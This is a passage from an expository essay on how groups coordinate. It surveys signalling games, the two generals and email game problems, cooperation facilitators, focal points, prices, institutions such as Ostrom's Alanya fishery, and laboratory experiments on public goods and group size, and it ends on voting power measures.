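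Ordinary life has many signals of this kind. Cuff and Zhao mention the card game bridge, in which players bid to inform their partners about their hands, but a bid may also become the contract the pair has to fulfil. Similarly, a voter who backs a hopeless candidate to show support for a policy gives up the chance to help decide who wins.

Reaching the 81% requires very long sequences and an elaborate code. In *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2013), 180 students played two 55-round games in pairs. Pairs who could not talk beforehand won an average of 26.2 rounds per game, slightly fewer than the 27.5 expected if Ben always guesses heads and Ann is always right. Pairs who could chat online for three minutes before each game won 31.9. The theoretical best is about 44.6, and the most successful pair won 44.

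The chat took place before the informed player saw the sequence, so it could not reveal any of the answers. Pairs could only use it to agree on a strategy, and most chose a poor one. In one session, many pairs agreed to guess the same side every time, and only 2 of 30 agreed to use deliberate mistakes as signals. Among pairs who could not talk, 5 of 30 seem to have worked out some signalling as they played, and they did better than the rest.

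These students wanted the same thing and had money at stake, yet they won far fewer rounds than they could have. Their main difficulty was thinking of a code, and a few more bits of chat would not have solved that. Practice may help, though not reliably. Pairs who could chat improved from 29.0 to 35.2 wins between games in one session but only from 31.2 to 32.1 in the other.

### Knowing that the other knows

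Even a message that arrives can leave people uncertain. Two allied generals are camped on opposite hills, with an enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone will lose. The first general sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn, but the enemy may capture him on the way. If the messenger gets through, the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that the second knows it. The second general sends a confirmation, but he cannot be sure that it arrived.

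No number of confirmations solves this if the generals insist on certainty. Suppose a plan ensured that neither general ever attacked alone, and consider the attack that follows the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way, and the other general must attack even if it does not arrive. But then they would attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. A plan can ensure that neither attacks alone only if the generals never attack or attack without waiting for any message.

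Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained that the generals need *common knowledge* of the plan to be certain of attacking together. Both must know it, both must know that both know it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds only one more level, so the generals can never reach common knowledge over an unreliable link. They also showed that uncertainty about timing is enough to cause the problem, even if every message eventually arrives.

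The generals demand certainty, but real people seldom do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, considers players who accept reasonable risks. Suppose an opportunity sometimes arises for Ann and Ben to make $100 each by acting together. Anyone who acts alone loses $150. Only Ann can see the opportunity. When it arises, her computer automatically sends Ben a message, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

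If Ben receives nothing, there is probably no opportunity, so he does not act. Now suppose Ann's computer has sent the first message and received no reply. Either her message got lost or his confirmation did. There is a 50.25% chance that it was her message, because his confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. If her message got lost, Ben has heard nothing and will not act. With those odds, acting would lose Ann about $26 on average, so she holds back. If Ben has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, he can work this out and holds back as well. The same reasoning applies after 2 messages or 200. They never act, although they always would if the messages were perfectly reliable.

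Rubinstein himself found this hard to believe, and thought that someone whose screen showed 17 messages would act. Two friends arranging lunch usually stop after one confirmation, and both turn up. People rarely reason through more than a few steps, and they expect others to stop early too.

Ann and Ben also have a small but important conflict of interest. Whoever acts alone bears the whole loss, so each has a reason to hold back. If they shared gains and losses, as a team would, they could agree that Ann always acts on an opportunity and that Ben acts if he receives the first message. When Ann heard nothing back, acting would earn the pair about $24 on average, while holding back would lose them about $75, because Ben may already have acted. She would therefore keep to the agreement, and they would succeed 99% of the time. They could also switch off the automatic confirmations, and then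 Ann would be willing to act even if she cared only about herself. The failure in Rubinstein's game therefore comes partly from incentives, which makes it a poor example of what goes wrong among people who fully agree.

A public announcement avoids the chain of confirmations because everyone who hears it can see that others hear it too. This is one reason public signals can matter in a protest. When a crowd has to rely on private messages, its chance of success depends heavily on how many people the plan needs. If a thousand people each have a 1% chance of missing the message, a plan that requires all of them will work about once in 23,000 attempts, while a plan that requires only 970 will almost never fail.

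## The case that a little coordination goes a long way

On the optimistic view, much of the gap between joint capacity and usable control is real but takes little coordination to close. The thousand protesters, for example, needed no extra messages once their plan allowed for 30 absences. The strongest formal support comes from engineers who study how several transmitters can share one receiver.

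### The cooperation facilitator

Take the lamp that follows Ann's and Ben's switches when they match and turns on or off at random when they differ. Suppose each of them has a long message for a neighbour who can see only the lamp. If they set their switches independently, they can get half a bit through per evening between them. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation*, add a *cooperation facilitator*, who hears from both senders before they begin. If Cara plays this part, it works as follows:

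1. Ann and Ben each tell Cara something about their message.
2. Cara compares what she has heard and sends each of them a short reply.
3. Ann and Ben each use their own message and Cara's reply to decide how to set their switch every evening.
4. The neighbour watches the lamp and works out both messages.

The reply is useful because Ann and Ben can send every message in several versions, each a different sequence of switch positions, and the neighbour has a list of all the versions. Cara looks for a version of Ann's message and a version of Ben's whose switch positions match unusually often, then tells Ann and Ben which versions to use.

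With a good code, Cara needs to return only as many bits as the coordination she creates. If the switches match on a share ½ + d of evenings instead of on half of them, the pair gains d bits per evening. For small d, the coordination takes about 2d²/ln 2 bits, so

gain ≈ 0.59 × √(bits returned)

Cutting the reply to a hundredth of its length therefore cuts the gain only to a tenth.

| Bits Cara returns per evening | Extra bits that reach the neighbour | Gain per bit returned |
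|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.029 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
| 0.00029 | 0.01 | 35 |
| 0.0000029 | 0.001 | 350 |

The last column has no upper limit, because the gain can exceed any multiple of the bits returned if the reply is short enough. Engineers call this an infinite slope, because a graph of the gain against the bits returned starts out vertical. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2016) proves this for any number of senders, under two conditions. Senders must be able to convey more by coordinating than by acting independently, and they must be able to do so using only combinations of actions that would sometimes occur under their best independent strategies. The matching lamp meets both conditions, but the hallway lamp fails the first because coordination doesn't increase its capacity.

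Ann and Ben could not get this effect by talking to each other. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014), which introduced the facilitator, notes that each bit two senders exchange directly raises their total by at most one bit. Cara can do better because she hears both messages before deciding what to say. The facilitator can also be a member of the group. Noorzad and colleagues describe a group of three senders in which one, who has no message of her own, hears the other two and then replies to them. If the senders had only one round of talk, her reply could not depend on what she heard, and there would be no gain.

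### What a single bit can do

Now suppose Ann and Ben have just two versions of each message, and Cara says only "first" or "second". Over 10,000 evenings, two random sequences of switch positions match about 5,000 times, give or take 50. The better of two such pairings has about 28 more matches on average than a single one, and each extra match carries an extra bit. One bit from Cara therefore adds about 28 bits, or about 280 over a million evenings.

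In *Every Bit Counts*, Kosut, Effros and Langberg (2021) proved a general version of this. When two senders use a channel n times, one bit from a facilitator who knows both messages can increase the number of message bits they transmit by an amount that grows with √n. This requires a channel where, as with the lamp, some combinations of actions convey more than others when the senders choose independently.

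This is a large gain from one bit, but a small improvement overall. The extra 28 bits come on top of about 5,000, and the 280 on top of about 500,000, so the gain per evening shrinks towards zero. *Negligible Cooperation* (Noorzad, Langberg and Effros, 2019) showed that if the senders only need a low error rate on average, a reply that grows more slowly than n can never change the long-run rate. If every possible pair of messages has to get through reliably, though, a fixed number of bits does raise the rate on some channels.

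*On the Power of Cooperation* constructs channels with far larger gains. Each of the two senders picks one of 2^m symbols, so the possible pairs form a square grid. If the pair falls on a good cell, the receiver sees both symbols; otherwise it sees only an error mark. Any large block of the grid is almost entirely bad, so independent senders who both use many symbols nearly always fail. But every short run of cells along a row or column contains at least one good cell, and the facilitator can tell a sender where it is. The reply needs only slightly more than log2 m bits, and the gain is about 0.76m bits minus the length of the reply. If m = 1,000 is large enough for the theorem to apply, a reply of about 13 bits produces a gain of about 750 bits. Doubling m doubles the gain and adds roughly one bit to the reply, so the gain is almost exponential in the reply's length.

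All these figures include only what the facilitator sends back. *Negligible Cooperation* points out that the total gain can never exceed what the senders tell her. A facilitator who adds 750 bits must therefore first receive at least 750.

These theorems are about channels and apply to publics only by analogy. They assume senders who agreed on a code in advance, follow it exactly and want only to get their messages through, and real publics have no such code. But the theorems do resolve one doubt about joint capacity, which is whether the extra information comes from the senders themselves. When Ann and Ben followed a radio presenter's coin, the coordination added no information of their own. Cara's reply, however, depends on what Ann and Ben want to say, so the extra bits come from them.

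### Focal points

Sometimes people can coordinate without sending a message. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place. Many picked the information desk at Grand Central Station. He called an answer that stands out in this way a *focal point*. If there are 1,000 plausible meeting places, a focal point replaces the message of about 10 bits that one person would need to send to tell the other where to go.

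Two people can coordinate without communicating only if they both find the same answer obvious. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that his students in the 1950s had a particular reason to think of Grand Central as a place to meet in New York. Most went to single-sex colleges in New England and met their dates in the city, and all their trains arrived at Grand Central. Students he asked decades later almost never gave that answer.

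People also overlook available focal points. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered pairs of students $5 each for choosing the same item from a list of three. When the list was two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When it was Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, the choices split almost evenly, and pairs matched no more often than by chance. Yet 92% picked Shanghai when asked to find the item that differed from the others. Students could easily have coordinated by choosing the odd one out, but the famous names seem to have distracted them from it.

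Disagreement weakens focal points further. In one of Schelling's informal tests, 36 of 42 people chose heads over tails when any match was equally good, so two of them picked at random would match about 75% of the time. In another version, matching on heads was better for one player and matching on tails was better for the other. According to the forum discussion *anchoring for coordination*, 16 of 22 people in the first role and 15 of 22 in the second still chose heads, so a random pair would match only 58% of the time. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that even minute differences in payoff can make focal points much less effective. Focal points therefore reduce the need to communicate, but they work poorly when interests differ even slightly.

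### Prices

Unlike a focal point, a price can signal that circumstances have changed. Hayek (1945) used the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. When tin becomes scarce, perhaps because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it, the price rises and tens of thousands of people who use tin start to economise. Hardly any of them know the cause, and they do not need to. Hayek thought the knowledge an economy depends on was too scattered and too local for a central board to collect, and he described prices as a system of telecommunications that passes on only what each person needs.

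Economists later made this precise. Hurwicz, and then Mount and Reiter (1974), showed that in a standard model economy, no well-behaved procedure can confirm that an allocation is efficient using smaller messages than market prices require. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved more broadly that any communication that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which each person would choose what the allocation gives them. This holds even if everyone is honest and obedient, so even a team would need something like prices.

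Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Complexity*, worked out how much a coordinator who knows everything has to broadcast. Suppose a million people each want a place on one of 100 courses, and each knows only which courses would suit her. Listing everyone's place would take about 6.6 million bits. Broadcasting something like a price for each course takes on the order of 100 × log2 1,000,000 ≈ 2,000 bits, and lets people sort themselves almost as well. Cummings and colleagues compute these prices for a slightly altered problem, in which everyone has a single best choice. With ordinary prices, many people would be indifferent between several courses and might all pick the same one.

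The saving depends on having many people and few kinds of things. If every place is unique, the coordinator has to broadcast a number of bits proportional to the number of people, and prices don't save much. The problem is worse when buyers care about which items they get together, as with radio licences for neighbouring regions. An efficient sale of 30 different items can then require a separate price for every possible bundle, or more than a billion prices. Nisan and Segal show that if the 30 items were identical, a very short exchange would come close to the best result.

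Real markets have no all-knowing coordinator, so people have to find the prices by bidding. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) compares this with having each person send one report to a planner. In its model, n people each want one item from a private list. If everyone sends a single short report, the best allocation may satisfy about √n times as many people as the planner's does in the worst case. For a million people, that is a factor of about 1,000. With k rounds of short messages, the factor falls to about n^(1/(k+1)), which is 100 after two rounds and 10 after five. A number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n is enough to get close to the best possible result.

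People can coordinate with little talk if they can respond to one another. Prices coordinate private plans, but they give more weight to people with more money. A town cannot choose a clean river through prices unless someone has first put a price on polluting it.

### Leaders and hierarchies

Groups often rely on leaders for shared decisions. A leader can create a focal point by announcing a time and place. A hierarchy can also gather what scattered people know. If a million people each hold one yes-or-no fact and everyone needs only the number of yeses, groups of ten could each report to a supervisor, who adds up the answers and passes the total to a supervisor one level higher. After six levels, the leader has the full count. She has heard only ten numbers, or about 170 bits, and can announce the result in 20 bits. This takes 111,111 supervisors. They would have to pass on far more information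 if it mattered which people had said yes.

### A fishery in Turkey

Written rules can partly replace a leader. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared fisheries, pastures, forests and water. One of her cases, based on fieldwork by Fikret Berkes, was the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which had about 100 fishers. In the early 1970s the fishers fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years working out a better system by trial and error.

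Each September the fishers list everyone with a license, including those outside the cooperative, and every usable fishing spot. The spots are far enough apart that nets at one do not block fish from the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting spots. Every day until January each moves one spot east, and from then until May each moves one spot west. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so everyone gets a fair chance at them.

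This takes little communication. With 30 boats and 30 spots, one draw contains about 108 bits, and each crew needs only the 5 bits that identify its own starting place. A fresh draw every day would take about 29,000 bits over the season. Enforcement takes little effort too. A crew whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early, so anyone who tries to take it will meet them. Few violations occurred, and the fishers settled them among themselves, usually at the coffeehouse.

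The rotation therefore dealt with incentives as well as communication, because the crews did the monitoring in the course of protecting their own catch.

### Who provides the institution?

Someone still had to spend ten years designing the system, and every fisher would benefit whether or not he had helped. An institution that solves a free-rider problem is itself a public good, so people have the same reason to leave the work of creating it to others. The political scientist Robert Bates raised this objection to accounts in which people agree on an institution simply because they all need it.

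Ostrom replied that people rarely have to create an institution all at once. They can begin with a small step that is worth taking by itself, and its success makes the next step easier. She traced this process in the groundwater basins around Los Angeles, where cities and companies were pumping out water faster than rain replaced it. The users formed associations, paid for studies of how much water there was, negotiated limits under court supervision and later set up public agencies to manage the supply. Pasadena, by far the largest user in one basin, began the legal action there in 1937, which fits Olson's point that a member with a large enough stake may act alone.

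The reply is convincing for places like California, but it relies on institutions that already existed. The water users had courts and government surveyors, and the fishers at Alanya could deposit their agreement with the mayor and the local police. People who lack such support, or whose first step brings no benefit until many others join, remain in a position closer to that of Olson's thousand members.

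### Who controls the coordinator?

Ann and Ben can tell Cara everything they want to say, but they hear only her short reply. The theorems treat her as a device that follows a fixed rule. If she had aims of her own, she could choose the reply that suited her, and neither Ann nor Ben could easily tell. Every supervisor in a hierarchy could do something similar, since the leader sees only totals.

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that large organisations inevitably come to serve their leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, a hard test because its members were committed to democracy. There were too many members to debate every decision, so they appointed officials. The officials gained experience and information that ordinary members lacked, and they controlled the party's newspapers and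 money. Most members were content to leave the work to them. As the officials came to depend on the party for their income and status, they grew cautious and put its survival ahead of its original aims.

If Michels was right, better coordination may increase what an organisation can do without increasing what its members control. A lottery followed by a fixed rotation is less exposed to this problem because it leaves nobody with much to decide, but it cannot respond if the fish change their route. Leaders can respond to surprises, but only because they have the discretion that Michels worried about.

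Ostrom's answer was that users can keep control of an institution if its rules allow them to. In the long-lasting cases she studied, most of the people affected by the rules could help change them, and the monitors were either users themselves or accountable to users. Farmers on the irrigation canals around Valencia, Spain, for instance, elect canal officials from among themselves, and those officials hold a weekly public court. Farmers there have governed their canals in much this way for centuries. This is good evidence against an iron law. But her communities ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, most of whom depended heavily on the resource and had good reason to watch the people in charge.

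A study of a larger organisation found that competition between leaders can have some of the same effects. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman examined the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union with around 100,000 members. It had two lasting internal parties, and members regularly voted the incumbents out. Lipset and his colleagues traced this to unusual conditions, including strong local branches, similar incomes and an active social life among printers outside the union's control. They doubted that many other unions could reproduce these conditions.

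## Do larger groups act together less well?

Olson expected larger groups to fall further short of what their members want because each member's share of the benefit shrinks. If he was right about the cause, size should do little harm when each person's return from helping stays the same. If communication is the main barrier, larger groups should do worse even when everyone wants the same thing, especially when everyone's choices have to match, because each added member might misjudge the others. If simple institutions are enough to coordinate people, a rule or a shared history should let a large group do about as well as a small one. Researchers can test these predictions in laboratory games, where they control the number of players and what each stands to gain.

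### Paying into a common pot

In a public goods game, each person receives some money every round and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. For every euro in the pot, each member of the group receives a fixed amount, whether or not she paid in. Economists call this amount the *marginal per capita return*. If it is 4 cents and the group has 100 members, paying in a euro costs the giver 96 cents and brings the group €4. Someone who starts a round with z euros and contributes b ends it with

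z − b + m × (everyone's contributions)

where m is the marginal per capita return. With N members, a contribution makes the group richer if m is above 1/N and makes the giver poorer if m is below 1. Between those limits, purely selfish players who think ahead would contribute nothing, however large or small the group.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 public goods games with 1,908 American students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When each dollar contributed returned 30 cents to every member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their money than groups of 4 and 10. When it returned 75 cents, group size made no clear difference.

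Large groups had much more to gain from cooperating in these games. At m = 0.30, each dollar in the pot produced $1.20 for a group of 4 and $30 for a group of 100. Contributing was also less risky in a large group. To break even in a group of 4, a contributor needed the others to give an average of 78% as much as she did, but in a group of 100 she needed only about 2%. Isaac and colleagues then lowered m to 0.03 in groups of 40, which raised the break-even level to 83%, and contributions fell steeply over the ten rounds.

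Most of the students played for extra course credit over several weeks, and the software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round. In later rounds, 35% to 45% of the members of the groups of 100 missed the round, compared with as many as 60% in groups of 4 with the lower return. Part of the large groups' advantage may therefore have come from better attendance. But groups of 40 who played for cash in a single sitting contributed even more, so the unusual procedure did not cause the students' generosity in large groups.

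In *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested much smaller returns. They linked four German laboratories over the internet, with a silent video feed so that participants could see that the other rooms were real. Each person received €1.20 in each of ten rounds, and eight groups played each version of the game.

| Group size | Return to each member per euro | Share contributed, first round | Share contributed, last round | Average over ten rounds |
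|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39% | 8% | 23% |

When the return was 4 cents, groups of 100 contributed nearly as much as groups of 8 whose members each had six times as much impact. The difference was not statistically significant, but eight groups of each size are too few to rule out a real gap of several percentage points. When the return was 2 cents, groups of 100 contributed half as much as the groups of 8.

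These results contradict Olson's claim that people will do nothing when their help makes almost no difference. But contributions fell in groups of every size, and by the last round the large groups were behaving almost as he predicted. Weimann and colleagues attribute the decline to people who are willing to cooperate but cut back when they see others giving less. In *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* (2014), an earlier version of the study, contributions fell less when participants did not find out what the others had given.

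A larger group can have more usable control and still fall further short of its joint capacity. Members of the groups of 100 with the 4-cent return earned about €2.00 each per round, compared with €1.52 in the groups of 8. But full cooperation would have earned them more than €4.50 each, compared with €2.40 in the groups of 8.

### Why a tiny return can be enough

Weimann and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when it is obvious to everyone that the whole group would gain. They call this *salience*, and estimate it by how far the return is above the level at which contributing starts to benefit the group:

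d = m − 1/N

The value of d is 0.125 for 8 people and 25 cents, 0.03 for 100 people and 4 cents, and 0.003 for 60 people and 2 cents. The last version had the lowest contributions in the table. The researchers predicted that contributions would rise with d, but by less with each further increase.

They formed this hypothesis after seeing the first results, so they tested it on eight new combinations of size and return, with groups of 20 to 60. Groups of 20 with a 6-cent return and groups of 100 with a 2-cent return both have a d of 0.01, and they contributed 12% and 13% on average, respectively. Across all 13 combinations, a curve based on d fit best in 8 of 12 statistical analyses.

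This is good evidence that d predicts contributions, but weaker evidence that salience is the reason. The researchers did not measure what participants found obvious. The number d also equals the group's net gain from a contributed euro divided by the number of members, so people who cared about the average member's gain would produce a similar pattern.

The results also allow a more direct test of Olson's own example, in which members divide a fixed benefit. This means comparing groups in which a euro produces the same total:

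| Total produced by one euro | Smaller groups | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20 people: 12% | 60 people: 11% |
| €2.00 | 8 people: 27% | 100 people: 13% |
| €2.40 | 40 people: 19% | 60 people: 20% |
| €3.60 | 30 people: 26% | 60 people: 26% |

Dividing the benefit among more people made almost no difference between 20 and 60 members. Going from 8 to 100 members halved the share each person gave, although the group of 100 still contributed about six times as much in total. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found a similar loss between groups of 4 and 10 when each member's return fell as the group grew. Olson therefore seems to have been right about the direction of the effect when members divide the benefit, but he overestimated its size.

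In the linked laboratories, even the groups of 8 were anonymous and could not talk, so they lacked the social pressure that Olson thought helped small groups. Weimann and colleagues accept that this setting represents large groups better than small ones. Their results show that a hundred strangers can cooperate about as well as eight when none of them can talk, but not how either group would compare with eight people who know each other and can talk.

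### When everyone has to match

Size does far more damage in a game that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) introduced in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. As Crawford (1991) explains in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, each then receives, in dollars,

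0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30, the most anyone can get. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when another chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Free riding on a group that chooses 7 by putting in less effort lowers a player's own payoff, so the only reason to choose less is the fear that somebody else will.

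In seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort was 1 in every round after the third. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 settled on 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of later experiments:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
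| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters because a player needs more confidence in each of the others as their number grows. Suppose she thinks each of them will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays better on average only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will choose 7. In a pair, she needs to be at least 50% sure of one person. In a group of 16, she needs to be about 95.5% sure of each of the other 15, if they choose independently.

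The players seem to have understood the game. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 84% of people in the large groups chose 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. Incentives therefore mattered even though everyone preferred the same outcome, because anyone who chose high effort risked bearing the loss alone.

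Pairs who stayed together had an advantage besides their small size. When players changed partners every round, their efforts drifted with no clear trend. Someone with a fixed partner can choose 7 for a few rounds to show that it is safe, but this is pointless with a partner she won't meet again.

A less demanding rule, which bases pay on the group's median effort, prevents the collapse because one cautious person cannot drag down a median. In a related game with this rule, members of groups of 9 earned more when the median was higher and lost money for choosing an effort far from it. Nearly every group settled on a single effort within ten rounds, but it was usually the median of the group's first round, even though everyone would have earned more at 7.

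Other experiments confirm that matching gets harder as groups grow. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023), in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, used a game modelled on a bank run, in which keeping money in the bank pays best if enough others do the same. When the better outcome was risky enough, groups larger than ten always settled on the worse one. They also never learned to coordinate by following public announcements, so people may not use a signal even when everyone can see it. The behaviour of groups of ten did not predict that of larger groups.

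The difficulty also appears outside risky choices. In *Adaptive group coordination*, group members each submitted a number, without talking, and tried to make the total match a target. After seeing the group's result, they tried again. If ten people learn that their total is 20 too low and each adds 20, they overshoot by 180. Small groups generally did better than large ones, but the large groups improved when members took on different roles and became more consistent.

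### Growing a large group

Most large organisations started small, and Weber tested whether this helps them coordinate. He used the lowest-effort game with groups of 12 students. Five groups that began at full size all fell to an effort of 1. Twelve other groups began as pairs and added members on a schedule everyone knew, nearly always one at a time.

In nine of these groups, newcomers had watched the earlier rounds, and everyone knew that they had. When these groups reached 12 members, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the other three. In those last three, it fell to 1 only once they had at least nine members. In the three groups where newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, the lowest effort fell to 1 by the time they had eight members.

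Newcomers needed very little information. The only result they saw each round was the lowest effort, a number from 1 to 7, or less than 3 bits. This was probably enough because everyone knew the newcomers had seen it, so the first pair's success could become common knowledge in a much larger group.

The evidence is promising but limited. A third of the groups with a shared history still failed, and their advantage over the other groups falls just short of statistical significance if each group counts as one observation. Weber also describes an experiment in which a manager chose how fast to add people. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, and the lowest effort dropped. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest efforts of 6 and 7.

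People may manage growth better when they can choose their own groups. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players of a similar game could leave a group or merge it with another, and larger groups could earn more. Large groups that coordinated well came to predominate in most communities. They grew from small "seed" groups whose members made the highest effort and did not panic when someone occasionally made less effort. Doubters eventually adopted the same habit.

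These results support the optimistic view, but a group needs to establish good habits while it is small. Weber's experiment offers no remedy for a large group that has already settled on a bad outcome, and he notes that large groups find this kind of game difficult even when they can communicate.

### The cost of taking part

Institutions that help groups cooperate also need people to run them, and taking part has a cost. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on this with 380 people in groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, everyone received 10 units of money and chose how much to put into a pot, which the researchers doubled.

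In 18 of the groups, members always shared the pot equally. In the other 58, they could abstain or vote to share it equally, to divide it among those who had contributed at least the average, or to divide it among those who had contributed no more than the average. Voting was free in some of these groups and cost 1 or 3 units in others. Three units were worth only about one British penny but were 30% of what a person received each round.

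| Arrangement | Average contribution, out of 10 | Abstentions | Average earnings per round, after voting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, equal shares | 3.9 | – | 13.9 |
| Free vote | 7.0 | 2% | 17.0 |
| Vote costs 1 unit | 6.4 | 27% | 15.7 |
| Vote costs 3 units | 5.1 | 40% | 13.4 |

When voting was free, most people voted to reward contributors, and contributions rose over time instead of falling. When voting cost 3 units, contributions were still higher than in groups without a vote, but people spent so much on voting that they ended up no better off.

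When voting was costly, the main change was that more and more people stopped voting. Those who still voted did not turn against contributors. In rounds where only some members of a group voted, abstainers did worse than voters if voting was free, but received 1.8 units more if it cost 3. When abstaining paid well, more people abstained in the next round. People who contributed more to the pot also voted more, so those who kept the system going paid for both. After the game, participants in the groups with the most expensive votes remembered abstaining less often than they had, which suggests that members may not notice how few people are keeping an institution going.

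Salahshour and colleagues caution that laboratory voting is not directly comparable to national politics. Their fee stands in for time, attention and effort, which may affect people differently. The vote also allowed groups to reward contributors, so the higher contributions do not show that voting alone makes people more cooperative.

Every group had five people, so the experiment cannot show how group size affects participation. In theory, people in larger groups should be more tempted to abstain, because each vote is less likely to decide the outcome while voting takes about the same effort. Yet millions of people vote in national elections, so they must have reasons beyond the effect of a single vote on their own earnings.

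### From a hundred people to millions

Group size did much less harm in the contribution games than in the matching games, partly because individual actions combine differently in the two. If one person in a hundred pays nothing into a pot, the group loses about 1% of what it could have had, whereas in van Huyck and colleagues' game, one person choosing the lowest effort wastes everyone else's effort.

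The good results from contribution games may not extend to whole populations. The smallest return Weimann and colleagues tested was 2 cents per euro, whereas if a million people divided the €2 that one euro produced, each would get 0.0002 cents. Their fitted curve still implies average contributions of about 9% when d is zero, where contributing brings the group no net gain. Some of the giving at very low returns may therefore be confusion or experimentation instead of cooperation.

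The participants also had advantages that a public lacks. They had already agreed to take part and answered questions to check that they understood the rules. After every round, they learned how much the group had given on average. The experimenters had thus done most of the work of getting people's attention and communicating with them before the first decision.

When everyone must match exactly, coordination gets harder as the group grows. In the lowest-effort game, a player in a group of a million would need to be about 99.99993% sure that each of the others would choose 7 before choosing it made sense. But few outcomes in a large population require everyone to match at once. Crawford compares two versions of a simpler game, in which people choose high or low effort and high effort is worthwhile only if others match it. If the whole population plays together, one person choosing low effort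 makes high effort the worse choice for everyone else. If people meet in random pairs, high effort remains the better choice as long as fewer than half the population choose low effort, whatever the population's size.

How well a group coordinates can depend more on how many people must match each other's actions at the same moment than on the size of the population. Millions of drivers can keep to the same side of the road because each one only has to match the cars coming the other way.

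## How much of what a public wants can votes and attention carry?

An election sets the date, the question and the rule for counting answers in advance, so millions of strangers can make one decision together. This fixed format also limits how much each of them can say. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes voting as a very low-bandwidth way to express an opinion. Someone who picks one of eight candidates sends three bits of information, then waits four years to send more.

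If 20 million people each vote for one of eight candidates, they send up to 60 million bits in total. The result carries at most 3 bits, because it identifies only which of the eight won. The electorate's joint capacity over who holds office is therefore 3 bits however many people vote, or about 0.002 bits a day over a four-year term. The vote totals can carry more, about 157 bits in this case, and losing parties may study them closely, but only the winner's identity is binding.

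Letting voters rank the candidates does not change this limit. A voter who ranks all eight sends up to 15.3 bits instead of 3, but the result is still one of eight. The extra bits can only make the winner more likely to be someone people want. To raise joint capacity, a public has to vote on more questions. Ten yes-or-no referendums provide a total of 10 bits, but people then have ten questions to think about.

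### The power to act

The voting rule affects how easily a group can use the capacity it has. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of this, which he called the power of a collectivity to act. It is the share of all possible patterns of yes and no votes that pass a proposal. With n members there are 2^n patterns, and if w of them pass,

A = w / 2^n

Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting*, sets out this measure and two others that Coleman defined for individuals. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns that would fail if she withdrew her yes. Her power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that would pass if she added it. For a committee of five:

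| Yes votes needed | Patterns that pass | Power to act | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 of 32 | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 6 of 32 | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| 5 | 1 of 32 | 3% | 100% | 3% |

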